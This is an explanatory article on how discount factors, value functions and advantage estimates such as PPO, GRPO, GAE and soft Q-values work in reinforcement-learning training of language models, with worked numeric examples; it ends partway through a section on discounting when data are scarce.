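# Value functions and the discount factor in reinforcement learning for language models

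## Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a given situation onward. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Much of classical reinforcement learning sets γ to 0.99 or less. Developers now use reinforcement learning as a late stage in training large language models. However, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all training frameworks for these models set γ to 1, so that a reward counts in full however late it comes.

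### One maths question

A language model asked "What is 17 + 25?" generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text. Suppose it writes "17", "+", "25", "=", "42" and then a marker that ends the answer. A small program compares 42 with the stored solution and returns 1. If the model had written 43, the program would have returned 0.

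A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward function and a discount factor γ. The table shows what each of these corresponds to in the example, and does the same for "policy" and "episode", which are also basic terms in the subject.

| Term | Definition | In the maths question |
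|---|---|---|
| State (s) | What the agent has in front of it when it acts | The question plus all tokens written so far |
| Action (a) | One choice by the agent | The next token |
| Transition | The rule that leads from a state and an action to the next state | Append the token to the text |
| Reward (r) | The number the agent receives for a step | 0 for every token but the last, then 1 or 0 |
| Policy (π) | The rule that gives each action a probability in each state | The language model |
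| Episode | One complete run | From the question to the end marker, or to a length limit |

The transition rule is deterministic, so appending "42" to a given text always yields the same longer text. In backgammon, the next position depends on the dice as well as the player's choice, and most classical problems have a similar source of chance. In text generation, all the chance lies in the policy, as Yang and colleagues point out. As a result, a researcher can go back to any point in a finished answer and have the model continue from exactly that state, which is seldom possible with a robot.

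A state is Markov if it contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. A single camera image often does not satisfy this condition. In text generation, the state trivially satisfies it because it is the whole history, at least until developers truncate or summarise a context that has grown too long.

The rules of a board game determine when it ends, but a language model ends its own answer by emitting an end marker, so the policy determines how many steps separate the first token from the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a reasoning model on data that included 26,000 maths questions with an average length of 122 tokens. The model could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and later 65,536. An answer that matched the reference earned 1 and any other answer earned 0, with a further reward for keeping to the required format. A single answer could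 therefore involve tens of thousands of decisions, and almost all the feedback on them was one number at the end. This was enough to raise the accuracy of one version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the 2024 papers of AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### The return and the discount factor

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards scaled down. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the return from step t as

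G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + … = Σ γ^k r_(t+k)

where k counts the steps of delay, starting from 0.

The return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. At γ = 1, rewards are not discounted. A common rule of thumb is that rewards still carry much weight for about 1/(1−γ) steps, which is called the effective horizon. γ is part of the task definition. Whoever sets up the training chooses it, and a different choice can change which policy is best.

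The maths question pays out only once, which simplifies the sum a great deal. Call the single reward at the end the terminal reward, R. Seen from a token k steps before the end, every term in the sum is zero except the last, so the return is γ^k R. If γ is 1, the return is R from every token in the answer. (Yang and colleagues number the steps differently and write γ^(T−t−1) R, where T is the length of the episode. It is the same quantity.)

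In the example, with γ = 0.9 and a correct answer, the end marker has a return of 1, the token "42" has 0.9, and the opening "17", five steps before the end, has 0.59. Every token of a wrong answer has a return of 0, whatever γ is. The effect of discounting grows with the length of the answer. With γ = 0.99, the return at the first token of a correct answer is about 0.37 if the answer runs to 100 tokens and about 0.00004 if it runs to 1,000. Discounting therefore favors short correct answers over long correct ones, even though the reward has no length term. Yang and colleagues see this as a possible way to control length that researchers have hardly explored.

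### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people preferred. The language model then writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, developers usually penalize the language model for drifting far from its starting point.

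In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program supplies the score by matching a final answer against a reference or by running code against tests. The maths question is an example. In *Lecture 3* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert describes RLHF and RLVR as the same algorithms with different reward sources.

PPO usually subtracts the drift penalty from the reward at every token, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes, so the final score is not the only reward. The return from a token is then the final score minus all the penalties still to come. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that adding up the penalties in this way may implicitly penalise long answers. The drift penalty can therefore discourage length even when γ is exactly 1, so an experiment on discounting has to separate the effect of the penalty from that of γ.

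### How PPO and GRPO update the model

Nearly all the experiments on γ in language models use one of a few policy-gradient algorithms. In each cycle of these algorithms, the current model writes a batch of answers, something scores them, and the algorithm assigns a weight to each token. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens with positive weights more probable and tokens with negative weights less probable.

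The algorithms differ mainly in the weight. REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest of them, can use the return G_t directly. The return is a noisy signal because almost every answer to an easy question earns a reward of 1, whether or not a particular token in it was a good choice. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline from the return to estimate the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

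*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. For language models, PPO works as follows.

1. The model samples answers, and the reward model or checking program scores them.
2. A second trained network, the critic, estimates at every token the return still to be expected. The algorithm combines these estimates with the observed rewards into a separate advantage for each token.
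3. The algorithm updates the model, often with several passes over the same batch, and updates the critic to predict returns more accurately.

PPO takes its name from a limit on step 3. The algorithm computes the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when it was sampled, and clips that ratio to a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. With that band, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further doesn't improve the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit, on a scale where a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. In PPO, the discount factor appears in both the returns that the critic learns to predict and the formula for the advantage.

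The critic takes substantial memory and computation because, according to *DeepSeekMath*, it is typically another model of about the same size as the policy. The paper adds that the critic is hard to make accurate at each token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO, which that paper introduced, has no critic. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. The algorithm scores each answer, subtracts the group's mean score, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result is the advantage of every token in that answer. The update then uses the same clipping idea as PPO.

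Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a question are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each token in a correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets about −0.58. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

This calculation does not use γ. Later work uses the same formula. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) states it for a checker that returns 0 or 1. The first token of a 30,000-token answer gets the same weight as the last, as it would with a terminal reward and γ = 1. A developer who chooses standard GRPO is in effect choosing an undiscounted objective, perhaps without having considered discounting.

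### What counts as one action

So far a step has meant a token, but a step can be defined in other ways, and the meaning of γ depends on the definition. In *GEM*, a collection of training environments for language-model agents, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) distinguish three options for what counts as an action: a single token, a whole response, or a whole interaction.

One of their environments is a guessing game in which the model guesses a hidden number from 1 to 50 and is told whether the number is larger or smaller, until it finds it. Each guess, together with any reasoning before it, is one turn. The hidden number is random and the replies come from outside the model, so the policy is no longer the only source of randomness. Suppose that a game takes six turns of 200 tokens each and ends with a reward of 1, and that γ is 0.99.

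If each token is an action, the episode has 1,200 steps and the return at the first token is about six millionths, so almost none of the reward reaches the opening guess. Liu and colleagues observe that successful training with tokens as actions tends to use a single outcome reward with γ = 1.

If each action is a whole response, the same game has six steps, and the return at the first guess is 0.95. Discounting then depends on the number of turns, not words, so a guess made after long deliberation is discounted no more than a hasty one. A single maths answer is a one-step episode. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which each choice brings an immediate reward and affects nothing later, so γ has no effect.

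Treating the whole interaction as one action collapses all six turns into a single step. Many researchers accept this to use GRPO on agents. GRPO compares answers that start from the same state, so using it at every turn would mean sampling a fresh group from each turn of each game, and the computation required would grow exponentially with the number of turns. Liu and colleagues identify two drawbacks of the single-step approach: rewards for individual turns are merged into one total, and γ is fixed at 1, so a win in six turns gets the same return as a win in twenty and nothing encourages the model to finish quickly.

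A reported value of γ is hard to interpret without the unit it applies to. At 200 tokens a turn, 0.99 per turn discounts a reward at about the same rate as 0.99995 per token. The name of the algorithm does not identify the unit. Lambert treats PPO with a critic as the standard example of the token-level view, while Liu and colleagues run PPO on turns in their experiments.

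## State-value, action-value and advantage functions

Each finished answer has a return. While the model is still writing, many continuations are possible, each with its own probability and return. A value function gives the average of these returns, weighted by probability. PPO trains a critic to estimate this average, while GRPO substitutes a group mean, which takes less compute.

### Definitions

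The state-value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the policy chooses every action from there on:

V(s) = E[ G_t | s_t = s ]

E stands for the average over everything random, which in text generation means the tokens the model has yet to draw. The action-value function Q(s,a) fixes the next action too. It is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards:

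Q(s,a) = E[ G_t | s_t = s, a_t = a ]

Every token in the vocabulary has a Q-value, including tokens that the model would almost never write. Averaging the Q-values with the policy's own probabilities gives V back:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The advantage is the difference between the two, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Because V is the average of the Q-values, the advantages in any state sum to zero when weighted by their actions' probabilities, so one token can be better than average only if another is worse. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that using the advantage as the weight in a policy-gradient update gives almost the lowest variance possible. But nobody knows the true advantage, so an algorithm has to estimate it.

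V, Q and A depend on the policy, so the same text can have different values before and after a training update. The optimal values V* and Q* do not depend on the current policy. V*(s) is the highest expected return any policy could achieve from s, and Q*(s,a) is the highest after taking a in s. V is an average of Q over the policy's choices, whereas V* is a maximum, V*(s) = max_a Q*(s,a), as *Q-SFT* (2024) sets out for language models. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally by always taking the action with the highest Q*.

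When a program checks the answer and γ is 1, V* is 1 for nearly every unfinished answer that has room left for a correction, so it tells us almost nothing about which ones are going well. Suppose the model has written "17 + 25 = 43" and the checker reads only the last number. Some policy would continue with "No, 42" and earn the full reward, so V* is still 1. The current model's V does distinguish between unfinished answers. If this model seldom corrects itself, V might be 0.99 after "42" and 0.05 after "43". PPO and GRPO both work with the values of the current policy.

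### The Bellman equations

The return has a recursive form: it equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the following step, G_t = r_t + γ G_(t+1). Taking the average of both sides gives the Bellman equation for V:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) [ r + γ V(s') ]

Here p(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', and the value of a terminal state is 0. The equation for the optimal values has a maximum over actions where this one has an average:

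V*(s) = max_a Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) [ r + γ V*(s') ]

Because transitions in text generation are deterministic, the sum over s' has one term, and the action value becomes, as He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, write it,

Q(s,a) = r + γ V(s')

With a terminal reward, r is 0 for every token but the last, so Q(s,a) = γ V(s') for those tokens. At γ = 1 this becomes V(s'), so the value of choosing a token equals the value of the text with that token appended. For the end marker, Q is the terminal reward R.

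A network that estimates V is therefore enough to compare candidate tokens. A researcher can append each candidate to the text and use the network to estimate the value of each result. In backgammon, the same comparison would also require averaging over the dice. Schulman and colleagues, who worked with simulated robots, learned V rather than Q because V has fewer inputs and is easier to learn.

These ideas predate large-scale machine learning. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, credits Richard Bellman with popularising the optimality equation in 1957. Claude Shannon had already suggested in 1950 that a chess program could use a function of a position and a move to decide whether the move was worth exploring. The letter Q comes from Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in a 1989 doctoral thesis. After each step, Q-learning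 moves its estimate of Q(s,a) slightly towards r + γ max_a' Q(s',a'), so it can learn Q* from experience without knowing the transition probabilities.

### Value as the probability of a correct answer

Now let γ be 1 and let the only reward be 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. The return from every token is then R, so V(s) is the expected value of R. The expected value of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1:

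V(s) = P( the answer will be correct | s )

*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a partial answer in the same way, as its expected final reward with γ = 1. This value depends on how the model being trained would continue from that point, under its usual sampling and length limit. An answer that hits the limit usually earns 0, so a sound but slow line of reasoning can have a low value.

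The advantage of a token is the change in this probability:

A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

The advantage of the end marker is R − V(s_t). The table gives invented values for two answers from a model that answers "What is 17 + 25?" correctly 90% of the time. One answer ends in 42 and the other in 43.

| Latest token | V in the correct answer | Advantage | V in the wrong answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
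| (prompt only) | 0.90 | | 0.90 | |
| 17 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| + | 0.92 | +0.02 | 0.92 | +0.02 |
| 25 | 0.94 | +0.02 | 0.94 | +0.02 |
| = | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 42 or 43 | 0.99 | +0.05 | 0.05 | −0.89 |
| end marker | reward 1 | +0.01 | reward 0 | −0.05 |
| Sum | | +0.10 | | −0.90 |

In each column of advantages, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the final reward and the value at the prompt:

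Σ_t A(s_t, a_t) = R − V(s_0)

The prompt and the outcome therefore determine the total advantage, and the intermediate values determine how it is divided among the tokens. In the wrong answer, "43" receives nearly all of the negative advantage, while the harmless tokens before it receive none.

The cancellation requires that each action fully determines the next state and that the reward arrives only at the end. Zhang (2026) lists these conditions as an explicit assumption in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. Plain text generation satisfies both. With tools, the first condition holds only if the history determines the tool's output. It fails in the guessing game because the hidden number is random. If a first guess of 25 happens to be right, the probability of success rises to 1. But the advantage of guessing 25 averages over all possible replies, so it does not include the luck of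 getting that particular reply.

V also can't be read as a probability when PPO applies a per-token drift penalty, because V then includes the expected penalties as well as the expected score.

### A short opening and a long one

Suppose a model begins its answer to a prompt in one of two ways. Opening A leads to a 10-token answer, and opening B leads to a 1,000-token answer.

| Opening | Probability | Length of answer | Q at γ = 1 | Advantage |
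|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 tokens | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.4 | 1,000 tokens | 0.75 | +0.15 |

The Q-values are the two success rates. The value of the prompt is their probability-weighted average, V = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6. Subtracting V from each Q-value gives advantages of −0.10 for A and 0.15 for B, which average to zero under the same weights: 0.6 × (−0.10) + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0. An update based on these advantages makes B more likely. The response lengths do not affect the calculation because γ = 1, but a γ below 1 would discount B's reward more heavily because B is 990 tokens longer.

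The outcome of a single answer can give the wrong idea of how good its first token was. Suppose the model opens with B and gets the answer wrong. The total advantage is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, with token B contributing +0.15 and the other 999 tokens together contributing −0.75. Training with exact values would still make B more probable after this failure.

Advantages also change as the model learns, and the advantage of a good choice shrinks as the model makes that choice more often. If updates raise the probability of B to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the two Q-values stay the same but V rises to 0.725. The advantage of B then drops to 0.025 and that of A falls to −0.225.

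### Estimating values

The most direct way to estimate V(s) is to have the model continue from s many times, score each result with a program, and average the scores. This Monte Carlo estimate approaches V(s) as the number of continuations grows. Chen and colleagues used it to build reference values for testing other methods, sampling 20 continuations for each of about 5,000 unfinished answers to maths problems.

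Averaging is unbiased but requires many continuations. If the true value is 0.6, the standard error of an average of 20 continuations is about 0.11, which is as large as the advantage of opening A. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,400 continuations. Even with only 20 continuations per position, estimating the value of every position in a 1,000-token answer would require generating about 10 million tokens.

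PPO trains a critic instead. In the simplest version, training reduces the squared difference between the critic's prediction at each token and the return that followed. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean return, which is V. Training rarely visits the same long text twice, so the critic has to generalise from similar texts. Chen and colleagues found that PPO critics for language models tended to predict little more than the average for the prompt.

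Another way to learn V is to use the critic's prediction at the next token, without waiting for the end of the answer. The temporal-difference error compares two successive predictions:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

In this formula, V is the critic's estimate. If δ_t is positive, the step turned out better than the critic predicted, and training raises V(s_t). Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

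The temporal-difference error is also an estimate of the advantage. If the critic were exact, δ_t would equal Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) for every token of generated text, with no sampling noise. If the environment's transitions were random, this would hold only on average. An inexact critic introduces a bias that collecting more answers does not remove. For example, if a critic outputs 0.9 at every position in the answer ending in 43, the temporal-difference error is −0.9 at the end marker and 0 at every earlier token, including "43".

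### Generalised advantage estimation

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) is a compromise between bootstrapping at once and waiting for the final reward. An estimator can add up the observed rewards for k steps and then rely on the critic for the rest:

A_t^(k) = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + … + γ^(k−1) r_(t+k−1) + γ^k V(s_(t+k)) − V(s_t)

A small k relies heavily on the critic, and a large k relies on what happened in one sampled answer. GAE averages over all k, giving the k-step estimate a weight of (1−λ)λ^(k−1), where λ is a number from 0 to 1. Each k-step estimate is itself a sum of temporal-difference errors, so the average simplifies to

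A_t^GAE = δ_t + γλ δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + … = Σ_l (γλ)^l δ_(t+l)

At λ = 0, only the first term, δ_t, remains. It has low variance, but errors in the critic bias it. At λ = 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed return minus V(s_t), which is R − V(s_t) when γ = 1 and the reward is terminal. This estimate does not bias the policy gradient, however inaccurate the critic is, but it has high variance because it depends on how every later token was sampled.

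With the flat critic, λ controls how strongly the final reward affects earlier tokens. In the wrong answer, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the advantage is −0.9 at the end marker, −0.86 at "43" and −0.70 at the opening "17". With λ = 1, it is −0.9 at every token. The difference is small in a six-token answer, but in a long one the final error barely affects the early tokens. Its weight 1,000 steps earlier is 0.95^1000, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. The sum effectively covers about 1/(1−γλ) steps, which is 20 here. Tokens further than that from the end receive a useful signal only if the critic provides it.

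In this respect λ acts like a second discount factor, but Schulman and colleagues distinguish its effect from that of γ. Setting γ below 1 changes the value function that the critic is trained to estimate, and biases the gradient of the total reward even if the critic is perfect. The value function doesn't depend on λ, and a λ below 1 causes bias only when the critic is inaccurate.

The 2015 paper defines its objective as the undiscounted sum of rewards and uses γ only to reduce variance. The best settings for balancing a pole on a simulated cart were γ from 0.96 to 0.99 and λ from 0.92 to 0.99. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, they were γ from 0.99 to 0.995 and λ from 0.96 to 0.99. The robot received a reward every hundredth of a second, so these values of γ gave it an effective horizon of one to two seconds, which may be long enough for most of the consequences of one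 movement to appear. A maths answer has no such stream of rewards, so the robot results are weak evidence for using the same γ on text.

### What GRPO's group average estimates

GRPO's group mean reward is a Monte Carlo estimate of V(s_0), the value at the prompt, and the algorithm uses it as the baseline at every later position too. Before division by the standard deviation, each token's advantage estimate is roughly R − V(s_0). PPO with λ = 1 would use R − V(s_t), and the exact advantage is V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t).

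The substitution still pushes the model in the right direction on average, because V(s_0) depends only on text before the token. He and colleagues prove for language models that such a baseline does not change the expected gradient. In the A/B example, a correct answer gets 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 and a wrong one gets −0.6. Half the answers that open with A are correct, so token A averages 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1. Token B averages 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = +0.15, and both averages equal the exact advantages.

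This estimate is noisy. In a group of 16, about ten answers will open with A. Their average score has a standard error of about 0.16, while the advantage to be detected is only 0.1. In the addition example, the harmless "17" gets −0.9 whenever the answer is wrong and +0.1 whenever it is right. These values cancel over many answers, but any single update may change the probability of "17" when it should not.

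He and colleagues extend the argument to tasks whose true rewards occur at intermediate tokens and are unobservable. A score for the whole answer is enough for an unbiased gradient if it equals the discounted sum of those hidden rewards. Rewards from before a token depend only on the text up to that point, so including them, like subtracting a baseline, does not bias the gradient. The result does not establish how many samples are necessary.

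### A language model's logits as action values

The methods so far estimate values with something added to the language model, either a critic or a set of samples. A different line of work finds values in the model itself. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token, and a softmax converts the logits l(s,a) into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp( l(s,a)/β ) / Σ_b exp( l(s,b)/β )

where β is the sampling temperature. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that the logits can stand for the optimal Q-values of a problem with a KL penalty. This is the drift penalty from RLHF. At each token it costs β log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ), where π_ref is the reference model, normally the model before reinforcement learning.

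With this penalty, it no longer pays to choose the best token every time, because a policy that did so would drift too far from the reference. The optimal policy spreads its probability:

π*(a|s) = exp( (Q*(s,a) − V*(s)) / β ), with V*(s) = β log Σ_a exp( Q*(s,a)/β )

V* is now a "soft" maximum of the Q-values, which approaches the ordinary maximum as β shrinks. The Q-values satisfy a soft Bellman equation:

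Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V*(s')

with V* = 0 after the end marker. The formula for π* is a softmax with Q* in the place of the logits. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward function.

The statement holds for some reward function, which may not be one that anyone wants. It is true even of an untrained network with random weights. Adding a constant, such as 5, to every logit in one state also leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the Q-values and the implied rewards. The result therefore does not imply that a model's logits predict whether its answer will be correct.

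Its practical use comes from a telescoping sum. Substituting the soft Bellman equation into the logarithm of the policy gives

β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V*(s') − V*(s)

The left side is a soft counterpart of the advantage, and it needs only the probabilities from two language models. Added up over an answer, the intermediate values cancel again:

Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) = V*(s_0) + Σ_t β log( π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) )

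Two answers to the same prompt have the same V*(s_0), so it cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. The result is the loss function of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. This loss was originally derived by treating a whole answer as one action, and the new derivation gives it a meaning at the level of tokens.

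The derivation sets γ to 1. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier versions of the link between rewards and Q-values required γ below 1, which RLHF typically does not use. They prove an undiscounted version for text. If γ were below 1, a term (1−γ)V*(s_t) would remain at each later token, and these terms would differ between the two answers. The values would cancel only in discounted totals, with each log-ratio multiplied by γ^t. Standard DPO therefore assumes an undiscounted objective, much as GRPO does. It also assumes that each token fully determines the next state.

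The experiments in the paper offer modest support for the token-level reading. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They then inserted two errors, a salary of 250k and a management position, into a summary of a post about a job offer. The log-ratios were distinctive for the tokens in both errors and comparable elsewhere. This was one of a few illustrative examples, and the researchers call for a larger study. In a second test, a search for high-probability answers that kept five candidates at a time raised the win rate against the preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. Searches that kept more candidates produced increasingly long summaries and lost this gain.

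### Soft values and ordinary values

The A/B example shows that soft values differ from success probabilities. For a terminal reward, the soft Bellman equation gives V*(s) = β log E[exp(R/β)], where the average is over the reference model's continuations. With the current model as the reference and β = 0.5, the soft value is 0.72 after A, 0.88 after B and 0.79 at the prompt. The soft advantages are −0.07 for A and +0.09 for B, compared with ordinary advantages of −0.10 and +0.15. The optimal policy under the penalty opens with B 48% of the time. As β approaches 0, this share rises only to 50%, the proportion of the reference model's correct answers that open with B.

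Zhang examines training that uses ordinary advantages in a formula of the same shape, multiplying each token's probability by exp(A/β) and rescaling. This generally produces a different policy from the one that is optimal for whole answers. In the example, the resulting policy opens with B 52% of the time, rising to 100% as β approaches 0. The ordinary advantage is calculated with the model's later behaviour held fixed, so B looks better because the model does better after it. The soft value includes possible improvement in the later tokens, and the model can improve a good deal after either opening. Zhang shows that using soft values in the formula recovers the policy that is optimal for whole answers.

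Not all log-ratios are advantages. *From r to Q* derives the identity for an optimal policy, and *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) stresses that an arbitrary model that scores text need not satisfy it. Comparing the probabilities of two models chosen for convenience may therefore give each token a number unrelated to expected reward. The same paper adds that a score for a finished answer does not determine how to divide the reward among its tokens. A learned model has to use other data or prior assumptions to divide it.

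Some researchers train models to estimate action values directly, which avoids relying on this identity. *Q-SFT* notes that this usually means adding a new output layer with fresh weights, because predicting values is very different from predicting the next token. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) instead applies Q-learning to the logits, in a task where the model must find a path through a graph. The model receives a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for any step between unconnected nodes.

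*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) learns soft action values for tokens and combines them using λ, as in GAE. It proves that each round of exact updates multiplies the largest error in the Q-values by at most γ(1−λ)/(1−λγ). With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, each round leaves at most 83% of that error. At γ = 1 and any λ below 1, the factor is 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the error shrinks.

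## Theory: how the discount factor sets the horizon

Whether a value of γ is high or low depends on the length of the episode. A γ of 0.99 reduces a reward at the end of a 20-step task by less than a fifth, but reduces one at the end of a 10,000-step task to almost zero. Converting γ into a number of steps makes it easier to compare with the episode length.

### Effective horizon and half-life

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, for ever. Its return is a geometric series:

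1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1−γ)

With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is 100, the same as the return from 100 undiscounted rewards. This is why 1/(1−γ) is used as a rule of thumb for the effective horizon. The weight on rewards falls gradually, with no cut-off. A reward 1/(1−γ) steps away still has a weight of about 1/e, or 0.37, and the rewards before it make up about 63% of the sum.

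The half-life is the delay that halves a reward. Solving γ^h = 0.5 gives

h = ln(0.5) / ln(γ)

When γ is near 1, the half-life of a reward's weight is about 0.69 times the effective horizon. The table gives the half-life, the effective horizon, and the weight γ^k on a reward k steps ahead.

| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
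| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | below 10⁻¹³⁰⁰ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻¹³¹ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

DeepSeek-R1 could write more than 30,000 tokens in one answer. At γ = 0.99 per token, a final reward of 1 would give a return of about 10⁻¹³¹ at the first token, which rounds to 0 in 32-bit floating point. Scaling up the reward would not help, because the returns at the last few tokens would grow by the same factor and still dominate the update. Even γ = 0.9999 would leave only 5% of the reward at the first token.

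The same γ does less harm when rewards arrive throughout an episode, because an agent with a horizon of 100 steps can still learn from the rewards of the next 100 steps.

### The two openings with a discount

In the example of the two openings, A led to a 10-token answer that was correct half the time, and B led to a 1,000-token answer that was correct three-quarters of the time. The reward arrives 9 steps after the opening token in one case and 999 steps after it in the other. At γ = 0.99, the action values become

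Q(A) = 0.5 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.457

Q(B) = 0.75 × 0.99⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.00003

The value of the prompt drops from 0.6 to 0.274. A's advantage rises from −0.10 to +0.183, and B's falls from +0.15 to −0.274. Training on these advantages would make A, the less accurate opening, more likely.

The two openings have equal value when 0.5γ⁹ = 0.75γ⁹⁹⁹, or γ⁹⁹⁰ = 2/3. This gives γ ≈ 0.9996 and an effective horizon of about 2,400 steps. An effective horizon that only matches the length of the answer is therefore too short. At γ = 0.999, the horizon is 1,000 steps, about the length of B's answer, but A still has the higher value, 0.496 to B's 0.276.

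The break-even γ moves closer to 1 when the extra tokens add less accuracy or when there are more of them. If B were correct 51% of the time, γ would have to exceed 0.99998 for B to have the higher value. If B were correct 75% of the time but took 30,000 tokens, the break-even γ would be about 0.999986.

### Reasons to discount

If discounting can reverse the ranking of two answers, there should be a good reason to use it. Researchers give several largely independent reasons, some of which don't apply to text.

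The most basic reason to discount is that an endless sum of rewards may be infinite, which leaves no way to compare two policies. With γ below 1 and rewards no larger than R_max, the return cannot exceed R_max/(1−γ). But a language model's answer ends at an end marker or a length limit, so the sum is finite anyway. Yang and colleagues give this as the reason γ is commonly 1 for language models. A length limit does make the value of a state depend on how many tokens remain. Researchers who train simulated robots under a time limit sometimes add the current time to the state for the same reason. In text generation, the model's context already determines how many tokens it has written, unless developers have truncated the context.

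Discounting also makes the Bellman update a contraction. The update replaces each value estimate with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If two sets of estimates differ by at most d before the update, they differ by at most γd afterwards, because the rewards are the same in both and γ multiplies everything else. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same values from any starting point, and at γ = 0.99 the largest error halves at least every 69 updates. At γ = 1 this argument fails, and convergence depends on episodes ending.

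A third interpretation treats γ as the probability that an episode continues after each step, rather than being interrupted with no further reward. The probability of reaching a reward k steps away is γ^k, so the expected undiscounted return with interruptions equals the expected discounted return without them. The expected number of steps before an interruption is 1/(1−γ). This interpretation gives a way to choose γ from data. If 1% of 30,000-token answers fail because of a broken connection or an impatient user, and the risk is the same at every token, γ should be about 0.9999997. A γ of 0.99 would mean that answers break off after 100 tokens on average. This model fits a length limit poorly, because a limit stops every answer at the same known point.

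A developer may also discount because they want the reward sooner. This reason does apply to language models, since long answers cost money and keep people waiting, but only a strong preference justifies a low γ. A developer who would give up 1% of the correct answers to save 1,000 tokens on each should choose γ^1000 = 0.99, or a γ of about 0.99999. Discounting is also an odd way to penalize length, because with rewards of 1 and 0 it doesn't favor shorter wrong answers. If a wrong answer earned −1, the model could even gain by padding answers that it expected to get wrong, since discounting shrinks a delayed penalty. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each token avoids both problems.

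### Discounting when data are scarce

The remaining reason applies even without a preference for early rewards. When the agent has learned from little data, a lower γ can produce a policy that performs better under the original, higher γ.

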